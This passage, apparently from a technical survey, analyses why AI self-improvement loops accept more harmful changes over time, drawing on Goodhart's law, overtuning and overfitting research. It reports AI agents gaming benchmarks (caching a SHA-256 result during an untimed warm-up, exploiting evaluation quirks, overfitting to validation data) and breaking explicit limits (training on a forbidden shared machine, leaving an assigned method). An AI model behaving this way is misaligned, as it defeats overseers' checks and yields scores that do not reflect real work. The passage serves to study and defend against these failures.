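Safdar and Saadeldin's agent left its first plateau when people expanded what it could do. They gave it research papers, let it edit code, and told it to base each idea on published work or admit that it hadn't. The loop accepted seven of the next 12 proposals. It then accepted only one of the last nine, so the new options were soon running out too.

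The three interventions happened together, so it is unclear which mattered most, but the agent's underlying model did not change. Under Fisher's model, improvements may have resumed because the new permissions added dimensions in which the network was still far from its optimum, so fairly large steps could help again.

Each new permission also gives the agent more ways to do damage. An agent that can only adjust settings has little opportunity to tamper with an evaluation, but one that can rewrite the code may be able to change how the program loads its test data or calculates its accuracy. Safdar and Saadeldin don't report any such tampering. They do report that the agent twice tried to train a network on a shared login computer despite an explicit ban. This happened early in the first phase, so it is hard to blame on a lack of easy improvements. The researchers then installed a script that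 blocked such attempts, so we can't tell from the later phases whether the agent would have tried more often as it ran out of options.

Demanding bolder ideas can also lead to more failures. On ImageNet, where every proposal was structural, only 12% succeeded and one lowered accuracy by 14.7 points. The larger dataset was probably part of the reason. The failures wasted only computing time, but the loop would have kept a bold change that raised the score for a bad reason.

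Li and colleagues' AutoResearchEval project gives some idea of how common such changes are. They ran the seven models three times on each of 36 research and engineering tasks and classified the best solution from each set of three. Of the 252 solutions, 111 combined known techniques, 16 exploited a quirk of the evaluation, and only three were novel. Shortcuts were therefore about five times as common as new ideas, and half of them came from GPT-5.5. The classification covers only finished solutions, so it doesn't show whether agents found the shortcuts late in a run or after a plateau.

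Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write down lessons from one task and use them on others, and one lesson recommended "semantic mocking". The model later took a shortcut that had nothing to do with running out of ideas. Asked to speed up SHA-256, a standard way to compute a file's digital fingerprint, it computed the fingerprint during the untimed warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.62, though the computation was no faster.

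They also let another model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrite an agent's standing instructions over four rounds. The new instructions told the agent to work out what the scoring program really rewards, to try one larger structural change whenever the score stopped rising, and to protect its best version. On one task, the agent rewrote its Python code in C instead of refining it further, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The gain may well be real, but C lacks Python's built-in protection against memory errors, so the C version needs checks that the Python version did not. Studying the scoring program can help an agent understand its task, but it can also lead the agent to a loophole. In this run, as in Safdar and Saadeldin's, the agent made larger changes because it had been told to. A reviewer looking for risky changes should start with those that follow a new permission or instruction,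 even if it came early in the run.

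## Why harmful changes can become a larger share of those accepted

As genuine gains become rarer, harmful changes can make up a larger share of what a loop accepts, even if the agent doesn't propose them more often. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear whether harmful changes remain as easy to find throughout a run. Loopholes can run out, but constraints can make harmful gains more common as the run continues.

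### The share formula

Let *g* be the chance that the next proposal is a genuine gain and *e* the chance that it is a harmful one, counting only proposals that the loop would accept. Setting aside flukes that do neither good nor harm, the harmful share of accepted changes is

share = *e* / (*g* + *e*).

Suppose *e* stays at 1% while *g* falls:

| Chance of a genuine gain (*g*) | Accepted per 100 proposals | Harmful per 100 proposals | Harmful share |
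|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 5% | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1 | 91% |

The number of harmful changes per 100 proposals is the same in every row, so their share of accepted changes rises only because the genuine gains have disappeared. Someone who read only the accepted changes would see mostly good ones early in the run and mostly bad ones late, even though the full set of proposals would show an agent no more dangerous than before.

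However, each genuine gain takes more proposals as *g* falls. At *g* = 20%, another 20 genuine gains take about 100 proposals, and the loop accepts one harmful change along the way. At *g* = 0.1%, they take about 20,000 proposals, and the loop accepts 200 harmful changes. So a loop that runs until it reaches a target score may accumulate most of its harm near the end. A further proposal is worth making only if *g* times the value of a genuine gain exceeds *e* times the damage from a harmful change. If the damage is four times the value and *e* is 1%, the loop should stop when *g* drops below 4%. At that point, only 20% of newly accepted changes are harmful.

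Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed a similar effect even though every attempt was an independent draw from the same unchanged model. They had language models write 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a collection of short coding tasks, and accepted the first program that passed a limited set of tests. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. The more attempts they allowed, the more often an accepted program was wrong. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, which left the hard tasks, where correct programs were rare but wrong ones could still pass the limited tests. If accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a correct one did good, the best policy for all four models was to stop after at most five attempts, even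 if computing was free.

This is indirect evidence about improvement loops, because the tasks were separate and no program built on an earlier one. The errors Stroebl and colleagues inspected were ordinary mistakes, such as mishandling an empty list. The effect was much weaker in some models than in others, and the researchers could not explain why. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports more false positives on harder benchmarks.

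### What the acceptance rule would have to do

A better acceptance rule could keep the share down by lowering *e*, but to hold it at 4.8% while *g* falls from 20% to 0.1%, the rule would have to cut *e* from 1% to 0.005%. That means stopping 199 of every 200 harmful changes it used to accept, without rejecting any more genuine improvements.

More checks of the same kind may not be enough. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined what happens when several language models judge the same answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so asking another judge often repeats the mistake. A majority vote can also increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a vote raises the acceptance rate of correct answers from 80% to 90%, and of wrong answers from 20% to 30%, the loop accepts 50% more wrong answers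 but only 12.5% more correct ones. Iyengar proved that comparing these two percentage increases determines whether voting helps when there are many candidates to choose from, and found that voting by real judges increased the wrong share on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

A stronger agent changes both how often it makes mistakes and how often those mistakes pass the tests. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that a wrong program was more likely to pass if a stronger model had written it. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that a smaller share of stronger models' passing programs were wrong. These findings can both be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. In a loop, this advantage could fade as genuine gains become rare for the stronger agent too, while its mistakes remain more likely to pass the tests.

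A loop's log doesn't show what share of its accepted changes are harmful. If one loop has *g* = 1% and *e* = 0.1%, and another has the two numbers swapped, both accept 1.1% of proposals, but the harmful share is 9% in the first and 91% in the second. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this for models trained on the verdicts of an automatic check. If the check accepts two answers and nothing else in the record depends on which is correct, more data from the same check can't distinguish them. No adjustment based on that record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking the correct ones. The paper proposes auditing some of the accepted answers by other means. In the example above, a careful review of 20 accepted changes would almost certainly be enough to tell the two loops apart.

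### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this idea, now known as Goodhart's law, its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished a year earlier. All four could affect the loop that sped up Liquid:

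- **Regressional:** choosing the fastest benchmark time also selects for lucky measurements, which is the winner's curse.
- **Extremal:** the loop reaches unusual programs for which benchmark speed and real speed no longer go together.
- **Causal:** the agent changes something that usually accompanies fast code, such as short functions, without making the code faster.
- **Adversarial:** the agent manipulates the measurement itself, for instance by storing the finished pages.

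Despite its name, Goodhart's law has exceptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as the true objective plus an error, and ask what happens to the true objective when someone selects only the highest scores. The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. If the objective and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve, part of every measured gain is real. The real part is

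variance of the objective / (variance of the objective + variance of the error).

If the objective's variance is four times the error's, 80% of a measured gain is real on average, however high the score goes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this result to cases where the objective and error are correlated and both follow bell curves. As long as the objective varies more than the error, raising the score also raises the objective, a case Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign".

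The outcome is worse if very large errors are more common than very large real gains. The highest scores then come mostly from errors, and selecting more strictly can lower the true objective. For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive, even if the score and the objective are correlated at 0.99.

Timing noise in Liquid's benchmark probably resembles the bell curve, but gains from exploits do not. Storing the finished pages could cut the measured time by 99%, while a genuine improvement late in a run might save 1%, so a sudden large gain at that stage is suspicious. However, these models treat optimization as a single selection from a fixed pool, while a loop builds each change on the last.

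### How a constraint narrows the choice

In the share formula, *e* is a given number, but near a constraint it can rise during a run even if the agent's tendencies stay the same.

An improvement loop can be compared to a walker on a hillside that slopes evenly upward to the north. Each point on the hillside represents a version of the program, and its height represents the score. A circular fence surrounds part of the hillside, and the ground outside it is off limits. The walker starts just inside the fence at its easternmost point, takes small steps in random directions, and keeps any step that leads uphill.

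At the starting point, north is uphill and east leads straight out through the fence. The uphill directions run from west through north to east, and half of them, from west to north, stay inside the fence.

In general, let θ be the angle between the direction of fastest gain and the outward normal, which is the direction that leads straight out through the fence. The uphill directions fill half a circle, and so do the directions that stay inside. The two halves overlap in a wedge of angle θ, so the fraction of small uphill steps that stay inside is

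θ / π,

or θ/180 in degrees.

As the walker follows the fence toward its northernmost point, the outward direction turns from east to north and θ shrinks. When θ is 18 degrees, only 10% of uphill steps stay inside. At the northernmost point, θ is zero and every uphill step leads outside. This point is the constrained optimum, the highest point the walker can reach without crossing the fence.

| Angle θ | Height gained, as a share of the possible climb | Random steps that go uphill and stay inside | Random steps that go uphill and cross the fence |
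|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 18° | 95% | 5% | 45% |
| 0° | 100% | 0% | 50% |

At all three points, half of the walker's random steps cross the fence, but the share of those steps that also go uphill changes. Steps that do both are harmful changes, so harmful proposals are twice as common in the last row as in the first. This is strong escalation, and it doesn't require the agent to react to failure or inherit earlier harm. It is an exception to the earlier argument that strong escalation needs premise 4 or 5, because that argument depended on harmful options staying equally common.

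A random walker would probably cross the fence early, since half of the uphill steps at the start lead outside it. If the agent usually avoids crossing the fence, the risk is concentrated late in the run. For example, if it refuses 99% of the steps that would cross, the harmful share of accepted changes is 1% at the start, 8% at 18 degrees and 100% at the top, where the loop accepts only one proposal in 200.

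The formula also holds when the hillside has more than two dimensions. *Markov Chain Analysis of Evolution Strategies on a Linear Constraint Optimization Problem* (Chotard, Auger and Hansen, 2014) studied random search near a single straight boundary. Only movement in one plane mattered, however many dimensions the problem had. That plane contains the direction of gain and the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The same fraction would therefore apply to a program with thousands of adjustable parts, as long as the steps are small and the agent is close to only one constraint.

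When a script enforces a constraint, the loop only slows down as it approaches the limit, but it may keep changes that violate the constraint if the constraint is just an instruction.

### Trading away what the score leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when a score leaves out something people care about. They assume that people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but that limited resources prevent all of them from increasing forever. In their model, the agent raises a fixed score that covers only some of these attributes until it can go no higher.

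Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The score counts only revenue and engagement:

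| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Trading diversity for revenue is worthwhile at first, because the system has little revenue and plenty of diversity. After the best point, every further gain in the score loses more value than it adds. The values here can't go below zero, so the loss is limited.

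Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its minimum. They also proved that the total value ends up arbitrarily low if extreme trade-offs always become either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. Extreme trade-offs typically become undesirable because of diminishing returns.

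Improvement loops often start with some waste that the agent can remove to raise the score without sacrificing anything else. For example, Liquid's switch to searching for a single byte made it faster without giving up anything obvious. Once such waste is gone, further speed requires sacrificing something, perhaps readable code or a safety check. This is a plausible reason for genuine gains to run out before harmful ones do. The theorems describe the end of the process, so they don't cover this early stage or show when it ends.

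People can control two of the assumptions. They can require the agent to leave the missing attributes unchanged, so that any gain in the score is a gain in total value. They can also revise the score regularly to cover whatever matters most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that these revisions guarantee improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough between them. A loop that makes a hundred changes overnight may be moving too fast for that guarantee to hold.

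### Following the score along a wall

The true objective can also fall when nothing is forbidden, because some combinations are impossible. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies this in agents trained by rewarding their actions. It describes each possible way of behaving by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Together these descriptions form a solid with flat sides, and the proxy reward and the true reward each rise steadily in one direction across it.

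The circular field illustrates this if the fence becomes a wall that the walker cannot cross. The score still rises to the north, but the true objective now rises in the direction 30 degrees east of north. The walker slides along the wall from the easternmost point to the northernmost. Every step in the first 60 degrees improves the true objective, which rises from 50% of its maximum to 100%. Every step in the last 30 degrees is harmful, because the true objective falls back to 87% while the score rises from 87% of its maximum to 100%.

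The true objective starts to fall when the angle between the score and the wall's outward normal becomes smaller than the angle between the score and the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the angle to the normal can only shrink or stay the same along the path of fastest gain, so the danger grows as optimization continues. But the true objective may never fall. If it pointed 30 degrees west of north, for example, it would rise all the way to the top.

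In the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The environments were small and artificial, such as grids in which an agent walks to a goal, so the percentage doesn't apply to coding agents. The experiments still show that a flawed score often causes no decline.

Karwowski and colleagues also devised a rule for when to stop. Given an upper limit on the angle between the score and the true objective, it stops the agent when the gain per unit of distance becomes too small to rule out harm. In the example, a limit of 30 degrees would stop the walker exactly at the turning point. But if the objective pointed 30 degrees west, the same rule would stop the walker at 50% of the objective's maximum instead of 87%. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. Stopping early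 is therefore safer but can sacrifice much of the reward, particularly if nobody knows how far the score is from the true objective.

### A test with a time limit

An acceptance rule can work as designed and still accept a harmful change every time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this in Proposition 2, using a benchmark with a time limit. The true score is the number of tasks a program eventually solves, and the benchmark score is the number it solves before the limit.

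Take six tasks and three updates, which is the case *k* = 3. The first program solves all six tasks, but too slowly for the benchmark. Each update makes one slow task fast and breaks another:

| Program | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Failed | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
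| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The benchmark score rises each time, so the loop accepts all three updates, and the program ends up solving half as many tasks as before. The same construction works for any number of updates. It doesn't require the agent to cheat or have any information about the benchmark.

This supports premise 3, but the harmful share is 100% from the first update and each update does the same amount of damage, so it isn't an example of escalation. The proof also shows only that such a sequence exists, not that a real agent would find one. A longer time limit would reveal the slow solutions, and the loop would then reject the first update. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the quick test for each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time budget.

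### When the share does not rise

Loopholes can run out too, so *e* may also fall. The harmful share still rises if *e* falls more slowly than *g*. Suppose *g* again starts at 20% and *e* at 1%, and *g* halves every 50 proposals, reaching 1.25% after 200. If *e* halves every 100 proposals, it ends at 0.25%, and the harmful share rises from 4.8% to 17% even though harmful changes are a quarter as frequent. If people patch loopholes quickly enough for *e* to halve every 25 proposals, the share falls to 0.3%.

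Some loopholes practically never run out, since an agent can always try another random seed. Zhao and colleagues note that a longer search gives agents more chances both to make genuine improvements and to hack the reward, so it's unclear from theory alone which chances will run out first.

The acceptance rule can also become stricter during the run. *SGM* (2025) describes a rule that limits the chance of accepting, at any point in the run, even one change that is not an improvement. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) does this by giving each successive edit a smaller share of a fixed error budget. This protects well against changes that score higher only by chance, but it also makes small genuine improvements harder to accept. It protects less against exploits, because their gains on the measured score are real and repeatable.

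New tools can replenish the genuine gains, as they did for Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, but they can also add harmful options. If a new tool raises *g* from 1% to 10% and *e* from 1% to 2%, the harmful share falls from 50% to 17%, but the number of harmful changes per 100 proposals doubles. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that evaluation falls behind as agents gain tools, because more combinations of tools create more ways to go wrong. Five tools form 10 pairs, but 20 tools form 190. Their proof that coverage declines toward zero assumes that evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. Restricting a new tool's permissions could reduce the number of combinations that need checking.

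The boundary argument doesn't apply if the best score lies well inside the permitted region. A learning rate can be too high as well as too low, and an agent that finds the best value has no reason to go near a constraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this case by assuming that more is always better. Numerical settings often have such an interior optimum, so a loop that only tunes them may stop improving. But a program can nearly always be made faster or cheaper to run by having it do less, so loops that optimize speed or cost are more likely to reach a constraint.

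Finally, agents can choose which changes to propose. An agent that understands a constraint can look for the few gains that respect it, and one that recognizes an exploit can decline to use it. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports an encouraging case from WebShop, a simulated online store whose reward is relatively easy to game. A system searching for better control rules for an agent found none worth accepting and left the agent unchanged, although it had plenty of budget left.

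The same understanding can help an agent find loopholes that random changes would miss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns that its measurements may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a score. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checks for robots, notes that a check may look reliable on ordinary behavior and then fail once a system searches for whatever the check scores highly. An estimate of *e* from ordinary programs, or from the first few proposals of a run, could therefore be much too low for the last few.

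## Overfitting through repeated selection in automated machine learning

A loop can accept bad changes even if the agent never exploits a flaw or breaks a constraint. Keeping whichever change scores highest favors changes that were measured with lucky errors, an effect called the winner's curse. Automated machine learning is a good place to study this effect because researchers have often recorded both the score that guided a search and a separate test score.

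### How much luck a long search adds

Suppose an agent tries many image classifiers that are all equally good. Each measured accuracy has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, which is about right for a 96% accurate model and 10,000 test images. The best measured accuracy will then be too high by the following amounts on average:

| Candidates tried | Standard deviations | Percentage points |
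|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.65 |

Luck inflates the best score almost as much over the first 10 candidates as over the next 990, because each record is harder to beat than the last. A new candidate has about a 1 in 160 chance of beating a score 2.5 standard deviations too high, and about a 1 in 1,500 chance if the score is 3.2 too high. With *N* candidates, the average inflation of the best score never exceeds √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations.

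Luck can still become a bigger problem late in a run, because real gains usually shrink while the measurement error stays the same. Suppose half of all proposals help and half hurt, with true effects that follow a bell curve. Early in the run, the effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. With a measurement error of 0.2 points, 96% of a measured gain is real on average, and only 6% of the changes that appear to help are harmful. Late in the run, the standard deviation of the effects falls to 0.1 points. Then only 20% of a measured gain is real on average, and 35% of the changes that appear to help are harmful.

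This is a mild form of weak escalation. In this example, the harmful share of accepted changes can't exceed 50%, which is what a loop would get by accepting changes at random. Changes that barely matter also can't do much damage.

### Overtuning

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that someone has to choose before training a model. A program that searches for good ones compares them on validation data, which it does not use for training. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, asked how often such a search replaces a good choice with a worse one that happened to score better. They call this "overtuning" and define it as

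overtuning = test error of the current choice − lowest test error of any choice so far.

A "choice" here is a configuration that had the best validation score so far when the search tried it. If the first choice has a test error of 10%, a later one reaches 8% and the final one has 8.5%, the overtuning is 0.5 percentage points, or 25% of the 2-point improvement the search had found. If the final choice instead has a test error of 10.5%, it is worse than the first choice. Schneider and colleagues call this severe overtuning.

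Overtuning requires at least one accepted change that improved the validation score but worsened the true result, so measuring overtuning comes close to measuring harmful changes. Inflated validation scores alone do not cause it, because the search still ranks the configurations correctly if every score is 2 points too high.

Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed data from seven earlier studies. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which the test score hardly improved, because the percentage of improvement lost means little when there was almost no improvement. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and about 10% had severe overtuning. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the lowest test error in a run is partly due to luck.

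They then examined 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. According to their statistical model, the odds of overtuning roughly doubled by the middle of the search and barely changed after that. Some early rise is inevitable, because a search that has selected only one configuration can't yet have replaced a better one. But the plateau counts against the idea that this risk keeps growing for as long as a search runs.

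Other conditions mattered at least as much as the length of the search. The odds were five times as high with CatBoost, a flexible model, as with a simple linear model. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds by 47%. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many different splits of the data, cut them by 38% compared with a single split.

Unlike a random search, an agent learns from earlier results. Schneider and colleagues also tested two optimizers that do this. Both overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. Learning from earlier scores therefore doesn't necessarily make a search more vulnerable to noise.

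### Research agents on MLE-bench

The MLE-bench benchmark tests agents on past machine-learning competitions hosted by Kaggle. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran AIDE and three newer agents on 22 of these competitions for 24 hours each. AIDE's medal rate kept rising throughout the 24 hours when measured by its own validation scores, but on the real test data it leveled off and then fell slightly.

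To measure this effect, Toledo and colleagues picked the final solution from each finished search by its test score instead of its validation score. The medal rate rose by 9 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. For two of the four agents, using test scores to guide the entire search brought no further gain. The agents had already found better solutions but submitted others. The true effect is probably smaller, because picking the best test score also selects for luck on the test data. The newer agents kept improving in runs of up to five days, so a decline is not inevitable.

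*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the problem to how agents scored their own solutions. Each solution could use its own split of the data, so a mediocre one could win by drawing an easy split. In one case, a bug gave a perfect validation score regardless of the data. No solution without the bug could beat that score, so the search made no further progress.

Their remedy was to fix the split before the search began. The agent trained on 80% of the data, and a separate program scored every solution on another 10% whose answers the agent could not see. The system used the last 10% only to choose the final solution. They measured success by percentile rank, an agent's position among a contest's entrants, where 100 is the best:

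| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The half-point drop in the first row is well within the margin of error, so those agents stalled but did not clearly get worse. With the fixed evaluation, the agents continued to improve. Choosing the final solution with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with the untouched data. If the agents had been overfitting to the search data, choosing with the untouched data should have worked clearly better.

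Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent evaluation caused the earlier decline. Their evidence supports this, but the new procedure also stopped agents from gaming their own scores, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, the same kind of agent stalled under one evaluation and improved under another, so run length can't have been the only cause.

### Why Kaggle competitors barely overfit

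Human competitors have reused test data for years with surprisingly little overfitting. On Kaggle, they submit predictions for an entire test set without seeing the answers. Kaggle immediately scores one part of the set for a public leaderboard, and reveals the scores on the rest only when the competition ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

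In the 34 competitions that used accuracy as the score, public and private accuracy nearly always rose together. In the one clear exception, the public and private data were not random samples from the same source. Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, in the four competitions with the most submissions. The largest gaps were about 1 percentage point, and in one competition the private scores were higher.

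The size of the test sets explains much of this. The busiest competition had about 35,000 submissions, but its public score used 249,344 examples, so the standard deviation of a measured accuracy is at most 0.1 percentage points. Even the highest-scoring of 35,000 equally good submissions would score only about 0.4 points above its true accuracy. One of the outliers had just 90 public examples. There the standard deviation could be as high as 5.3 points, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good submissions could score 17 points above its true accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 examples.

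There were still signs of slight overfitting. In the four busiest competitions, gaps too large to be due to chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if competitors gradually adapted to the public data. The effect was too small to change which submissions ranked near the top.

### What is different in an agent loop

Kaggle competitors can't see the test answers or alter the scoring program, and Kaggle limits how often they may submit. An agent in an improvement loop may face none of these limits. It may be able to read the evaluation data, compute its own score, or try random seeds until one scores well, as some of Anthropic's research agents have done.

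Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested how much an agent's access to validation data affects overfitting. They ran Claude-based agents on eight machine-learning tasks, for up to several hundred iterations each. The agents received a score after each attempt but could not see the validation examples. On all eight tasks, the validation score stayed close to a held-out score throughout the run.

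The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score "at all costs". On several tasks they also made overfitting easier by using fewer examples or deliberately adding wrong labels. In 38 of the 102 cases where an agent set a new record, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. The two scores were usually close early in a run and diverged once the agent started training on the validation examples. So the risk did escalate within these runs, but the researchers had given agents both the opportunity and the pressure to overfit. The experiment doesn't show that agents turn to such methods because they have run out of better ones.

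Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect the overfitting. They had a model summarize each record-setting solution in at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and gave the summary to a new agent that otherwise had only the training data. A summary that short can describe a real improvement, such as a better optimizer and a larger batch size, but it can't hold thousands of memorized answers. The new agent failed to match the original score in all 38 overfitted cases and in only 6 of the other 64. A reviewer could use the same test on the late changes of an overnight run.

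Hiding the examples may not always be enough to prevent overfitting. He et al. did not encourage their agents to overfit, but found that gains inside the loops were at least twice as large as gains on separate tests.

Building each change on the last also creates a risk that the table of lucky scores leaves out. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme version. For example, an agent could submit 1,000 sets of random guesses to a test with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. The luckiest set would get about 52.6% right. But if the agent took every set that scored above 50% and let them vote on each answer, the result would be about 61% right, even though the agent knows nothing about the questions and would score 50% on new ones.

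The inflation from this trick grows with the square root of the number of submissions, much faster than inflation from the winner's curse alone. An ordinary loop doesn't do this deliberately, but it could produce a similar effect by accident if it keeps hundreds of small changes because each got a few more test examples right.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed an algorithm, the Ladder, that limits how much an agent can learn from its scores. It works as follows:

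1. Choose a margin, for example 1 percentage point.
2. Measure the error of each new submission on the hidden data.
3. If the error is lower than the recorded best by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin, record it as the new best and report it.
4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

The first submission always counts as an improvement. Five submissions might go like this:

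| Submission | Measured error | Error needed to improve | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | any | 10% |
| 2 | 9.6% | below 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 8.7% | below 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 8.1% | below 8% | 9% |
| 5 | 7.4% | below 8% | 7% |

After the second submission, the agent can't tell whether its error was 9.6% or 30%. The voting trick depends on small differences between scores, and the Ladder hides most of them. With a margin of 1 point, the reported error can fall only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions the agent makes.

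Let *k* be the number of submissions and *n* the number of hidden examples. Under the voting attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt proved that with a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3),

whatever strategy the agent uses. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 submissions makes the ordinary leaderboard's error under attack about 32 times as large, as long as it is still small, but it barely changes the Ladder's limit.

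A suitable margin is hard to choose in advance, so a second version calculates one from the data. A new submission must beat the old best by at least one standard error of the difference between them. If one image classifier is right and the other wrong on 2% of 10,000 images, the margin is about 0.14 percentage points, or 14 images. Most of the changes that Safdar and Saadeldin's loop accepted between proposals 14 and 42 were too small to meet that margin. The test is fairly lenient, since a submission only as good as the old best has roughly a 15% chance of passing.

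The Ladder's obvious drawback is that it rejects small but real improvements. In practice this may not matter much. Blum and Hardt applied the second version to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and the top of the ranking hardly changed. Bertran and colleagues went further and told their agents only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, these agents did as well as or slightly better than agents that received full scores.

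Running several agents in parallel weakens the protection if each has its own Ladder on the same data. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also does not protect against an agent that can read the answers, because it can beat any margin.

### A test assembled after the search

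Another protection is to test the result on data that nobody had collected when the search ran. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, did this with a version of Karpathy's loop. The agent wrote programs that combined the predictions of 23 professional forecasters into one forecast of economic growth in the euro area. The loop scored each program on 65 quarters ending in 2016. Three separate runs performed 661 experiments in total. Shin assembled data for the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 only after the runs had finished, then scored the final programs on them.

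The table gives each program's forecast error relative to a simple average of the 23 predictions, so a value below 1 beats the average:

| | Search period | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three programs beat the simple average during the search, but the one from Run 3 did worse than it afterwards. The program from Run 2 had the most inflated score but was still the best, so a large gap is not by itself a reason to reject a result. Part of each gap may come from changes in the economy. With only 36 quarters, none of the differences from the simple average was statistically significant.

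Shin also scored intermediate versions from each run. In Runs 1 and 2, the final program beat the intermediate versions in both periods, so the later improvements probably weren't just noise. In Run 3, the final program blended in a second forecasting method, which lowered the relative error from 0.869 to 0.808 in the search period but raised it from 1.020 to 1.089 in the later one. When Shin rebuilt the dataset from newer sources, the final version did better than the intermediate one in the later period, but only with the pandemic quarters of 2020 included. The effect of the late change in Run 3 is therefore uncertain.

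The logs also showed that all three runs moved beyond their assigned task as gains became harder to find. Shin had asked the agent to find a way of tuning one particular method and told it not to combine that method with others. This resembles an agent breaking constraints once its easy options run out, but the same instructions also told it to try "more radical approaches" if it had no ideas left. Run 2 abandoned the assigned method and produced the best forecasts, while Run 3 stayed closest to it and produced the worst. Testing the programs on later data measured only how well they forecast, so whether they followed the instructions had to be checked in the logs.

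Even data collected afterwards may not be entirely new to the agent, because the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.6, may have learned about the economy of 2017 to 2025 during training. The test also works only once, because revising the programs in response to the results would make those 36 quarters part of the search.

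## Patches that pass the tests but are wrong in automated program repair

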